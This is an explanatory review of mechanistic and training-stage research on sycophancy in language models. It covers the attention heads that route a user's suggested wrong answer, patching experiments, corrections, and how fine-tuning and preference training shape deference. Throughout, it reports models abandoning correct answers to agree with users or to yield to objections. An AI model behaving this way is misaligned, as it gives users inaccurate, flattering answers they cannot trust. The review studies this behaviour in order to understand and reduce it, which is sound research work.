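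Activation patching changes a model's internal activity instead of reading it. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the internal activity from the first run and inserts one piece of it into the second. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that piece carried information about which landmark was in the sentence.

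To study influence, researchers pair a plain prompt with one that contains an opinion or an appeal. Suppose that C is the correct answer and B the one the user suggests. In the plain run, the logit of C is 4 higher than that of B. In the influenced run it is 2 lower, a difference of −2. After the researcher copies one signal from the plain run into the influenced run, the difference is 1. The recovery is the part of the gap that the patch closed:

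$$\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5$$

If C and B were the only possible answers, the probability of C would be 98% in the plain run, 12% in the influenced run and 73% after the patch. A patch with a recovery of 0.5 can therefore change the answer from B back to C. The same patch has a recovery of 0.71 when calculated from probabilities, so scores from studies that use different measures are not comparable.

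*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of a patch also matters. Copying a signal from the plain run into the influenced run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the original answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original signal was necessary. If either of two heads can produce the original answer alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity would miss both. Some networks also have backup heads, which take over part of another head's work when that head is broken, making it look less important than it was. A patch also reveals only components whose activity differs between the two prompts, so it misses parts of the network that do the same work in both runs, such as those that parse the question.

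Most studies patch one place at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several places together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much such patches miss in one idealised case, with interactions of up to third order: 30% of the dimensions of the possible interactions when two places are involved, and 71.4% when there are five.

### The layers where the answer changes

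*When Truth Is Overridden* used the logit lens to find the layers at which a user's opinion changes the answer. The researchers put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, always naming a wrong option. Seven open models agreed with the wrong option 63.7% of the time on average. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no strong preference for any option, with or without the opinion. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer took the lead when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer took the lead when it did. With an opinion in the prompt, the correct answer had no strong lead at any layer, so the model does not appear to reach the right answer first and then abandon it.

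The researchers also tested causation by copying activity between runs, a method called patching. Copying activity from plain runs into opinion runs made Llama agree with the user less often, and the reverse made it agree more often. But they patched layer 32, the last in the network, where the activity is almost the finished prediction. A patch there should change the answer wherever in the network the opinion entered, so the result shows little about the mechanism.

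### Heads that copy the option they attend to

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced the change to individual attention heads. They gave four open models 489 factual questions with four options each. In the persuasive version, the user argued for a wrong answer before listing the options. Each question had nine such appeals, three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. They instructed the models to put accuracy above agreement. Even so, when a model had answered a question correctly without an appeal, adding one led to a wrong answer 34% of the time in Gemma-3 12B and 63% in OLMo-2 7B, with Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 4B in between.

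The researchers then selected cases where an appeal had clearly switched the answer to the intended one. They replaced the output of each head, one at a time, with its output from the plain run. In Llama, replacing the output of one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average, and the next best head raised it by 12.00. Gemma and OLMo also had a single leading head, while Qwen had two in the same layer. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads.

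The heads mostly copy the answer rather than work it out, despite their name. By layer 17, the tokens of each option carry a code for that option, and the head copies this code to the last position. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When an appeal succeeds, the output jumps from the correct answer's corner to the promoted answer's corner. The study left out close calls, so the jump may look sharper than it usually is. Patching only the three dimensions that contain the pyramid restored 50.41 points in Llama, while patching the rest of the head's output restored nothing.

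If a decision head only copies, an appeal could change the answer just by redirecting the head's attention. To test this, Sun and colleagues restored the head's attention from the plain run but left the information available for copying as it was in the persuaded run. In Llama, this recovered 42.10 points, compared with 47.28 when they restored the head's full output. The table gives both figures for all five heads, and the results of a correction the researchers later trained.

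| Model | Recovery, full output (points) | Recovery, attention only (points) | Accuracy under persuasion, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.28 | 42.10 | 53.70% → 75.13% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 65.72 | 56.87 | 67.61% → 79.91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 36.42 | 27.05 | 48.81% → 90.08% |
| Qwen3 4B, head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 52.38% → 75.13% (both heads) |
| Qwen3 4B, head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | |

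Attention accounts for most of the recovery in every model, but for less of it in OLMo and Qwen than in Llama. Patching one place at a time can miss joint effects. In a separate run of the experiment, Qwen's two heads recovered 28 and 36 points when patched individually but 80 points when patched together, which is more than their sum.

### One number for each option

A head's score for a token depends on the residual stream at both ends, the position doing the attending and the token it might attend to. Sun and colleagues found that a simple product comes close to the decision heads' scores. For a token $j$,

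$$\text{score}_j \approx c \times q \times k_j$$

where $c$ is a constant, $q$ is a number computed from the last token of the prompt, and $k_j$ is a number computed from token $j$. Both $c$ and $q$ are positive and the same for every option, so the option with the largest $k$ gets the most attention. The researchers call $k$ the option-routing feature. It is one-dimensional because a single number per token is enough to rank the options. The approximation isn't perfect. On the factual questions, it picked out about 75 to 80% of the three tokens that received the most attention.

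To test whether the feature causes the choice, the researchers deleted it from all tokens and then added a large amount of it to the end of one option. They did this with each of the four options, so a model that ignored the change would pick the boosted option 25% of the time. Llama picked it 56% of the time and the other models 76 to 90%. Adding a random pattern of activity instead left the rate at about 25%. The added amount was eight times the feature's usual standard deviation, so the experiment shows that the feature can control the choice but doesn't measure how much its ordinary variation affects it.

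The remaining step is to trace how the words of the appeal affect the feature. Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the promoted answer with a neutral phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They left the list of options unchanged and kept only the rewritten prompts that the model answered correctly. The experiment can therefore show which earlier components respond to the name, but not how often removing the name would defeat an appeal.

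In each model, they picked eight heads from the layers before the decision heads and copied those heads' outputs at the option tokens from one version of the prompt into the other. The probability of the correct answer differs between the two versions, and the table shows how much of that difference the copying reproduced.

| Model | Copying from the named to the neutral appeal | Copying from the neutral to the named appeal |
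|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

Eight heads account for much of the persuasion effect in Llama and OLMo, but at most about a third in Qwen. In Gemma, replacing these heads' activity with their activity from the neutral appeal restores much of the correct answer, but the heads aren't enough to produce the persuasion on their own. This link is less well established than the later ones.

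There is better evidence that early layers act through the decision heads. When the researchers patched whole early layers but held the decision heads' attention fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared. Transferring only the altered attention to a fresh run restored much of the effect.

The paper describes the early heads as reading persuasive keywords, which is somewhat simplified. When these heads attended from the text of the promoted option to the appeal, 28.6% of their attention went to names and fragments of names, which made up 5.5% of the appeal tokens. More than half went to other words. In another experiment, the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The share of appeals that produced a wrong answer fell from 47% to 34% in Llama and from 54% to 27% in Qwen, and the same decision heads still had the largest effects.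 Naming the wrong answer thus accounts for much of an appeal's success, but the circuit also responds to a description that the model has to connect with one of the options.

### A correction to the decision heads

If the decision heads' attention controls the outcome, a small change to how they compute attention should make a model harder to persuade. Sun and colleagues trained such a change without altering the original weights. It extracts two numbers from each token and uses them to adjust the token's attention score. On questions not used in training, it raised accuracy under persuasion by between 12.30 points in Gemma and 41.27 points in OLMo. The models kept at least 95% of their correct answers to plain questions. The same training applied to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect, and reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points.

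The correction is not specific to the wording of the appeals. When the researchers trained it on two of the three types of appeal, accuracy against the third rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

This remedy needs a further test because all the appeals argued for wrong answers, so a model could do well by giving less weight to anything the user argues for. The decision heads also handle good evidence. Sun and colleagues showed this with BBQ, a set of questions that at first lack the information needed to answer them. The right reply is "cannot be determined" until an added passage supplies that information. They copied the output of Llama's decision head from the run with the added passage into the run without it. The answer changed to the supported one in 44.6% of cases, more than with any other head in the model. Copying the output of Gemma's head changed 47.4% of answers, while Qwen's two heads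 changed only 6.0% and 1.4%. Sun and colleagues report no test of whether corrected models still change their answers when a passage gives them good reason to, so the trade-off between resisting users and accepting corrections could reappear.

### When a stated opinion enters

A user who says "I believe the answer is (B)" gives an opinion but no argument. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for where such an opinion enters the computation. They used science and medicine questions from MMLU and studied Llama-3.1-8B most closely, with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B for comparison. They kept questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after seeing the opinion.

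Plain runs and opinion runs differ both in the signals that carry the opinion and in the signals that deliver the final answer, so comparing them mixes the two. Chen and colleagues therefore added a control. Suppose the correct answer is D, helium, and the user suggests B, hydrogen. In the control, the user gives no opinion, but helium and hydrogen swap letters, so helium is now option B. The model's reply changes from D to B in both cases, but B is correct only in the control. A component that matters in both cases is probably part of how the model ordinarily answers questions, while one that matters only after an opinion probably has to do with the opinion.

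The researchers patched the last token's residual stream one layer at a time, using activity from the plain run. In the control, patching made almost no difference up to layer 16 and a large difference from layer 17, so the network retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards. In the opinion runs, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, so something about the opinion was already present at the last position several layers before retrieval. The logit lens doesn't detect it there, which is why it shows a change only at about the depth that *When Truth Is Overridden* reported.

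Patching individual heads revealed two groups. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that affected the answer after the user stated an opinion were largely the same as in the control (their effects had a correlation of 0.85). In the earlier layers, some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had an effect only when the user had stated an opinion. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on internal activity, could read the user's answer, but not the correct one, from the output of these heads. In Llama, restoring the four strongest opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% (the researchers had selected only sycophantic cases) to 13.5%. The signal is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, where restoring ten heads left 18.6% and 23.0% of answers sycophantic.

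Ablation is a cruder test because it sets a head's output to zero, which removes everything the head does. In Llama, ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy on questions that followed a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. The largest gains from a single head were 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. Removing several heads together eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and reduced accuracy only slightly.

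### Copying words or following an opinion

The prompts might make copying look like agreement. Chen and colleagues began the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", nearly the same words as the user's, and let the model fill in the letter. Transformers have induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. The researchers measured how strongly every head in the three models behaves this way. None of the opinion heads met both of their criteria for an induction head.

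They also had the user describe the answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of "hydrogen". Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects in Llama were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer, and when the researchers switched to TriviaQA, whose questions have no options or letters. The TriviaQA result is the best evidence that the opinion heads matter outside multiple choice, although the researchers measured only the first token of short factual answers.

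The opinion heads may carry the answer itself or something like a pointer to it, such as "the option the user named". To find out, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one TriviaQA question to an unrelated one. If the output contained the answer, the first question's wrong answer should become more likely in the second, where nobody had mentioned it. This happened when they moved the output of the late retrieval heads. With opinion heads, the effect was about a fifth as large, which suggests that they mostly carry a pointer that later layers resolve using the prompt. The comparison may somewhat understate how much of the answer the opinion heads carry, since an early signal passes through more layers before it reaches the output and may get lost for other reasons.

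### Doubt without an alternative

When a user says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the network has no suggested answer to carry forward. Llama-3.1-8B still changed a correct answer in 38.6% of cases, compared with 32.8% when the user stated a wrong opinion together with the question. Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer, and the heads' effects in the two situations had a correlation of 0.27.

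Several of the heads that mattered only for doubt encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user objected. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which lets another replace it. Mistral also used a largely separate set of heads for doubt. Gemma changed its answer so rarely that there were only twelve usable cases, too few to analyze.

Earlier work found heads that respond to such objections but did not compare them with heads that respond to a stated opinion. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used patching to locate 64 heads behind sycophancy and examined how much they attend to sentences that challenge the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that heads linked to sycophancy in Gemma-3 attend mainly to the later part of a conversation, where the objection is. The finding that doubt has separate heads also fits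 the weight-removal experiment, which made Llama much less responsive to endorsed answers but only slightly less responsive to doubt. Removing the response to stated opinions might therefore leave the response to "Are you sure?" almost intact.

### How the two circuits fit together

Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied two closely related Llama models and agree about the last stage. Both found that attention heads at layer 17 deliver whichever answer the model will give, and that influence redirects these heads without damaging them. Chen and colleagues objected that Sun and colleagues had traced the earlier stage only to a band of layers, without showing that particular heads carry the persuasive signal. The experiments with eight early heads partly answer this objection, at least for Llama and OLMo.

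The two accounts differ on where the influence is stored before it takes effect. Sun and colleagues find it at the option tokens, as a larger value of the routing feature, while Chen and colleagues find it at the last token. The order of the prompt probably explains some of this difference. In the persuasion experiment, the appeal came before the options, so the representations of the option tokens could include information from it. When a user objects in a second turn, the options come before the objection, so it can't change their representations, and information about the user's opinion has to reach the last token by another route.

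This is hard to explain with the formula that gives each option one number, because the last token contributes only $q$, which scales the scores of all options equally and so cannot favour one of them. If the opinion is stored at the last token, either the retrieval heads respond to more of that token's content than $q$ captures, or other heads produce the effect. Running one model on a set of prompts, half with the opinion before the options and half with it after, would show which.

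Both circuits also help to interpret the stronger claim that influence erases the correct answer. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a wrong hint to medical exam questions and attributed it to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a physician. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct answer from the last token's activity, then applied the probes to runs with a hint. When a physician's hint had changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers was about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the network had erased its knowledge of the answer.

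A simpler reading is that the retrieval heads copied the hinted option to the last position instead of the correct one. The correct option could still be encoded at its own tokens, which these probes did not cover. Another of the paper's results fits this reading. Adding the change in activity that a hint caused on a particular question reproduced 63 to 82% of the changed answers, but adding the average change over all questions did almost nothing. If the signal indicates which option to choose, averaging over hints for A, B, C and D would largely cancel it out.

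*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can detect that a statement is wrong and still agree with it. Pandey found attention heads that signal the error both when the model evaluates the statement by itself and when a user presses the model to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy (69% to 70%). Chen and colleagues suspect that the heads track truth rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. The two findings are compatible, since one group of heads could carry what the user said and another whether it is false. Pandey tested twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a model with more than 12 billion, so the circuits they found may look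 different in larger models.

### Whether the network weighs arguments

Earlier parts of the network might evaluate an argument before they mark an option, even though a decision head doesn't. Some evidence suggests that these earlier parts respond to more than the mention of an answer. In the medical experiment, a physician's hint reduced Llama's accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student reduced it far less. The logit lens showed the same pattern inside the network. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that the internal activity for beginners, intermediates and experts overlapped almost completely, and concluded that models do not represent expertise. But in most of its prompts the user claimed the expertise, whereas the medical hints came from somebody else. Both results fit the behavioural finding that an outside expert's credentials influence models far more than a user's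 own, which have little effect.

A model could respond to a source's status without weighing what the source says. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, appeals based on logic did more damage than the other two types in all four models, but the margins of error were wide, and an appeal may sound logical and still be a bad argument. Neither of the circuit studies compared strong and weak arguments for the same answer. A researcher could write pairs of appeals that name the same people and places equally often, one with relevant evidence and one with irrelevant, and measure the routing feature for each. If the feature responds only to names and emphasis, its value should be the same for both. A larger value after relevant evidence would show that an earlier stage distinguishes good reasons from bad ones, and the next step would be to find that stage.

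### Repetition, framing and the origin of the circuit

No one has yet shown that repetition works through these heads, and results from Llama-3.1-8B give reason to doubt it. The model readily changes its answers to match a stated opinion, but when Bouleimen and colleagues repeated statements in a news feed, its truth ratings rose by only 0.10 on a seven-point scale. The tasks also differ, because a user's opinion picks out one of several answers, while a repeated statement doesn't indicate which rating to give. The internal signal might have to carry something more general, such as the fact that the statement is familiar.

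The same methods could settle this, and Gemma-3-4b and Qwen2.5-7B would be better subjects because repetition raised their truth ratings by about a full point. A researcher would use stated opinions to find the opinion heads in these models, then remove those heads and run the repetition test again. If repetition still raises truth ratings, it works through another route. Patching between a run with a new statement and a run with a repeated one could then locate that route and help test the fluency account.

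For framing and related biases, the internal evidence is mostly correlational. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) added text to questions to encourage confirmation bias or availability bias, and found that attention to the wrong answer increased. A circuit like Sun and colleagues' would produce this increase, but attention could also increase because the model has already selected the wrong answer for another reason. Only an intervention, such as restoring the original attention, would distinguish these explanations.

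Finding a circuit also doesn't explain why training produced it, as Griffin and colleagues noted for the illusory truth effect. Heads that pick an option according to the context are useful for any question about a passage, so training would favor them even if the text contained no gullible people. The heads that carry a user's opinion to the last position are harder to explain this way, because following a wrong opinion makes the answer worse. They could come from text in which people agree with one another or from raters who preferred agreeable answers, and the circuit would look the same in either case.

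## Finding the training stage at which the effect appears

A model's training history can help show whether its deference to users came from ordinary text or from raters. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a few publish one from the end of every stage along with most of the training data. A researcher can run the same test on the base model, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the released model. If deference increases sharply between two checkpoints, the training stage between them is the most likely cause.

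### Problems with testing base models

Base models only continue text, so a test written for assistants may measure something else in them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at every training stage and ran into this problem repeatedly. In one test, a model reads a Reddit post by someone whom other users judged to be in the wrong, and gives only a verdict. The base version of SmolLM3 sided with the poster in 0.2% of cases and the base version of OLMo 3 in 99.7%. Each gave nearly the same label every time, so neither was judging the posts. Comparing either figure with a later checkpoint's would show a large change in apparent sycophancy, even though the base model's figure doesn't measure sycophancy.

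Incoherent text causes a similar distortion. When people asked for advice, 26% of the OLMo 3 base model's replies validated their feelings, compared with 84% after supervised fine-tuning. But only about a third of the base model's replies were coherent and relevant, and 47% of those validated feelings. More than a third of the apparent rise therefore came from counting incoherent or irrelevant replies.

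The wording of a base model's prompt can also suggest an answer. In their factual test, Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain document containing a question, the model's first answer and the user's objection, followed by "Revised Answer:". Text after such a label usually differs from the original answer, so a base model may change its answer just because of the label. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by reading the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. They also ran every model with and without chat formatting.

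Even a clean comparison can mislead, because a later stage may reveal a tendency without creating it. Suppose a base model has learned from its text that people tend to agree with each other, but rarely shows this because its prompts don't look like conversations. Fine-tuning that only teaches it to reply as an assistant would make the tendency visible, and anyone relying on the comparison would wrongly attribute it to the fine-tuning data. To find out which stage created the tendency, researchers have to vary the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data separately.

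### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a method called cross-tuning to test whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, the example requests and answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2, which had been used for OLMo, consists mostly of dialogues, while Flan, which had been used for T5, collects over a thousand language tasks. If a bias comes from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should show similar biases, whereas if it comes from pretraining, the two versions of each model should.

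The study measured 32 biases known from human psychology, including anchoring, framing and the bandwagon effect. Each score, from −1 to 1, compares the model's answers with and without the suspected trigger. A positive score means the model was biased in the same direction as people.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds. Some results varied widely. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, so a single run could have given either a positive or a negative score. The table gives the average and range over the three seeds for three biases related to influence and belief.

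| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.06) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.27) | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.23) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.31) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.05) |

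Changing the pretrained model had a large effect on framing and belief bias, but changing the instruction data had little. The bandwagon effect, the closest of the 32 biases to going along with other people's opinions, showed no clear pattern.

Belief bias also shows how a later training stage can reveal a tendency from an earlier one. Before fine-tuning, neither base model showed a significant bias on valid arguments (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning on either dataset, OLMo's score was negative and T5's was positive, so the direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model. A researcher who only compared the stages would have attributed the bias to fine-tuning.

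To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point and measured how well different groupings separated the points. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. A clustering algorithm given the scores for individual scenarios, but no labels, nearly reproduced the grouping by pretrained model. Pretraining thus mattered more than instruction data, but a score of 0.104 is still weak grouping.

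The experiment may understate the influence of fine-tuning. To save computing time, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5, fully fine-tuned on Flan, scored 0.44 for framing and 0.50 for belief bias, compared with 0.11 and 0.10 for the researchers' version. Its framing score was also higher than that of the original fine-tuned OLMo (0.35), so the large difference between the two families in the table might not appear with full fine-tuning. Six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by pretrained model, which partly answers this objection.

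Biases that originate in a pretrained model don't necessarily come from its pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and network design as well as in pretraining text, and any of these differences could have shaped the biases. The result is therefore as compatible with an accidental explanation as with a corpus explanation.

### The case against preference training

Researchers have disputed the origin of sycophancy more than that of any other influence effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five commercial assistants, all trained with human feedback, and examined whether the feedback had contributed. The researchers took human preference data from Anthropic, had a language model describe each pair of answers by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features. The statistical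 model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. The analysis showed that preference data could reward sycophancy, but it did not show how sycophantic the assistants had been before preference training.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains formally how a mild preference among raters could become a strong habit in a model. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

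$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equally good, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning then changes the probability of each answer from $\pi_0(y)$ to

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly training pursues the reward. The odds of an agreeing answer are multiplied by 1.5 to the power $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5, that is a factor of 7.6, so a model that agreed 30% of the time would now agree 76% of the time.

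*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an argument that the covariance between agreement and reward determines whether preference training initially makes a model more or less sycophantic. Agreement increases at first only if the model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers. If they earn less, preference training reduces sycophancy. Under the formula, training can't raise a probability of zero, so the argument explains how a tendency grows but assumes that earlier training produced it. The analysis also assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation.

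Whether agreement earns more reward in practice depends on the data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries.

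Much of this preference is reasonable, because a user who makes a correct claim deserves agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so human feedback doesn't reward flattery in every dataset. But, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model could learn from many cases where agreement was deserved that agreement is generally rewarded.

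### Three open models at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested the usual account directly on three benchmarks, using SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (which was trained from Llama 3.1). In SycEval, the model answers questions about mathematics and medicine, and a user argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the Perez opinion test, users describe themselves and their views before asking for the model's position, and a neutral model would side with them half the time. ELEPHANT measures whether a model protects a user's self-image when giving advice, for instance by validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

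| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
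| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are the main sources of sycophancy.

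The table supports this well for the social test, where supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 27 to 35 points. For opinions, the percentages of the final score make the earlier stages look more important than they were, because even a neutral model would score 50%. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had reached 85% of its final score but only 68% of its final margin above 50%. Its largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

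The averages also omit some effects of preference training. During that stage, the share of replies that avoided giving direct guidance to Reddit users who had been in the wrong rose by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 points in Tülu 3, but the ELEPHANT average in the table leaves this measure out. Each released checkpoint comes from a single training run, and scores varied enough between seeds in the cross-tuning study that a change of two or three points is weak evidence about a stage's effect.

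### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. A model may defer to a claim included in the prompt with the question, or it may answer first and give in when the user objects. They tested both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five families (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), using four sets of multiple-choice questions.

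They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the answer that the claim supports. The model's lead is

$$\log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The answer can change to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. For example, a push of 3 can overturn a base model's lead of 2, while a push of 4 leaves a later checkpoint's lead of 8 intact. The later checkpoint changes its answer less often even though the claim influences it more.

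Post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. So when a model changes fewer answers after post-training, as SmolLM3 did on SycEval, it may be because its answers are firmer rather than because it is more resistant to users.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models and the released models trained from them were compared on which of two sources or wordings had the larger effect, such as a professor or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. Post-training mostly made the differences larger.

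Much of this deference may be a response to the mere mention of an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. In base models, a stranger described as nearly always wrong had about the same influence as this bare mention. A professor therefore influenced base models somewhat more than a bare mention did, but a bad source did not influence them less, which bears on whether sycophancy is a form of updating.

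Giving in to an objection looks much more like a product of post-training. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept their firmest ones. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage.

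Naming an alternative had an even larger effect. Post-trained models adopted the wrong answer on 12 to 52% of the questions they could answer when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer. In most of these models, holding an answer firmly hardly reduced how often they switched. Qwen2.5 was an exception. Its released version gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

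These results help explain why base models scored so high on SycEval. Yang and colleagues presented half of the objections before the question and half after the model's answer, then pooled the results, so their score combines the two behaviours. Every objection also named a wrong answer, and the mention alone may have influenced base models. Both studies still found substantial sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

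### A case where preference training matters

OLMo 3 is a counterexample to any general claim that preference training plays a minor role. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model gave up correct answers after objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference training, then stayed about the same. On SycEval, preference training added only 3.3 points. The type of objection may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues found that models use partly separate attention heads to respond to objections that don't suggest another answer. OLMo 3 also gave in to 60.5% of SycEval's objections before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

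Other models had produced the preference data, so human raters were not the cause here. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is better, but it is also 22.5 times as sycophantic. After training on these pairs alone, OLMo 3 had a sycophancy rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's answers counted as preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

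This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints because it changes one thing and keeps the prompts and answers the same. It also shows why "preference training" is too broad an explanation. Preference training slightly reduced sycophancy in the official Tülu 3, which agrees with the findings of Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues. But when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

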